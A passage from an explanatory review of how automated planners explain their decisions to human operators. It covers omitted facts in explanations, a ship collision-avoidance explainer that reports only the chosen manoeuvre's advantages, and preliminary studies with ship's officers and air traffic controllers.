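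The operator knows the correct clearing time but thinks this robot can't clear rubble. The minimally complete explanation is "there is rubble", which is true, and the operator accepts the detour. The planner's error is in its 4-move figure for the clearing time, which the operator never hears. The longer, monotonic explanation includes that figure, so the operator would have had a chance to object.

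An omission like this matters when a different value for the missing fact would change the plan. In this example, the detour is the best plan only if clearing takes at least 2 moves. The planner could add "unless the robot can clear the rubble in fewer than 2 moves", which gives the operator something specific to check. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* suggests explanations like this, which identify the smallest change in conditions that would change the decision.

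Some explanation methods are designed to leave out the plan's disadvantages. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains the choices of a collision-avoidance planner for ships. The planner adds up seven costs for each manoeuvre, such as collision risk and deviation from the course, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain why the chosen manoeuvre beat an alternative, the system considers only the costs on which the chosen one does better, and mentions the one with the largest difference.

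Suppose a turn scores 2 for collision risk and 5 for deviation, while the alternative scores 6 and 2. The planner chooses the turn because its total is lower, 7 against 8, and the explanation is that the turn keeps a greater distance from the other ship. The explanation can't include the turn's larger deviation, although this is the best argument for the alternative. An officer can still see both courses on the chart, but has to notice the extra deviation without help.

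### Evidence from professional operators

Few studies of planning explanations have tested professional operators. Eifler and colleagues explain that experts are scarce and hard to reach. They invented their task about a parent's afternoon partly because many people are familiar with such afternoons, which makes up for some of the missing expertise. Everyday experience can't replace expertise in air traffic control in the same way.

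Jose and colleagues tested their explanations on four experienced ship's officers. Each watched videos of four encounters with other vessels and decided whether to accept the planner's manoeuvre. They accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four rejections came from one encounter with two oncoming vessels, in which the officers wanted to contact the other ships and take a different route that broke a collision rule. The planner couldn't contact other ships, so an explanation based on its costs couldn't address their objection. Someone without experience at sea would probably not have thought of that objection.

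The officers found the explanations useful for understanding the planner, but they were less sure that the information was enough for a decision. Their ratings pointed to a higher workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in a simple encounter because the route was clear from the chart. Another thought explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved. The study didn't test this, since officers could pause and rewind the videos. It also had no trials without explanations, and Jose and colleagues warn that novelty may explain some of the enthusiasm.

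Air traffic controllers diagnosed faults better than the drone experiments with students might suggest. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to comment aloud while two AI agents directed simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides on one instruction at a time, while the other, Falcon, optimises the plans of several aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that affected the agent's decision. With Falcon, it also drew the planned routes.

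The markings helped controllers work out why Hawk was too cautious. Hawk had treated a slower aircraft as a risk because a faster one was catching up, but the speed difference was only 12 knots, which the controllers called "basically nothing". They also noticed that Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation, though they couldn't tell why. Falcon's complete plans gave them more information but were harder to follow ("it is a lot to interpret").

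In this study, explanations could justifiably lower trust. The controllers often judged the agents to be below professional standards and became more negative when an agent repeated a mistake. They may have done better than the students because they already had a clear idea of what a good plan looks like. But they had been asked to examine the agents and had no traffic of their own to handle. Procter and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary and report comments, not the share of errors that controllers caught.

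Both of these studies used simulations, and neither put professionals under real time pressure. The main evidence on time pressure comes from novices choosing between two drones. Published evidence from explanation tools in everyday use still seems to be missing, including in spacecraft operations and emergency response.
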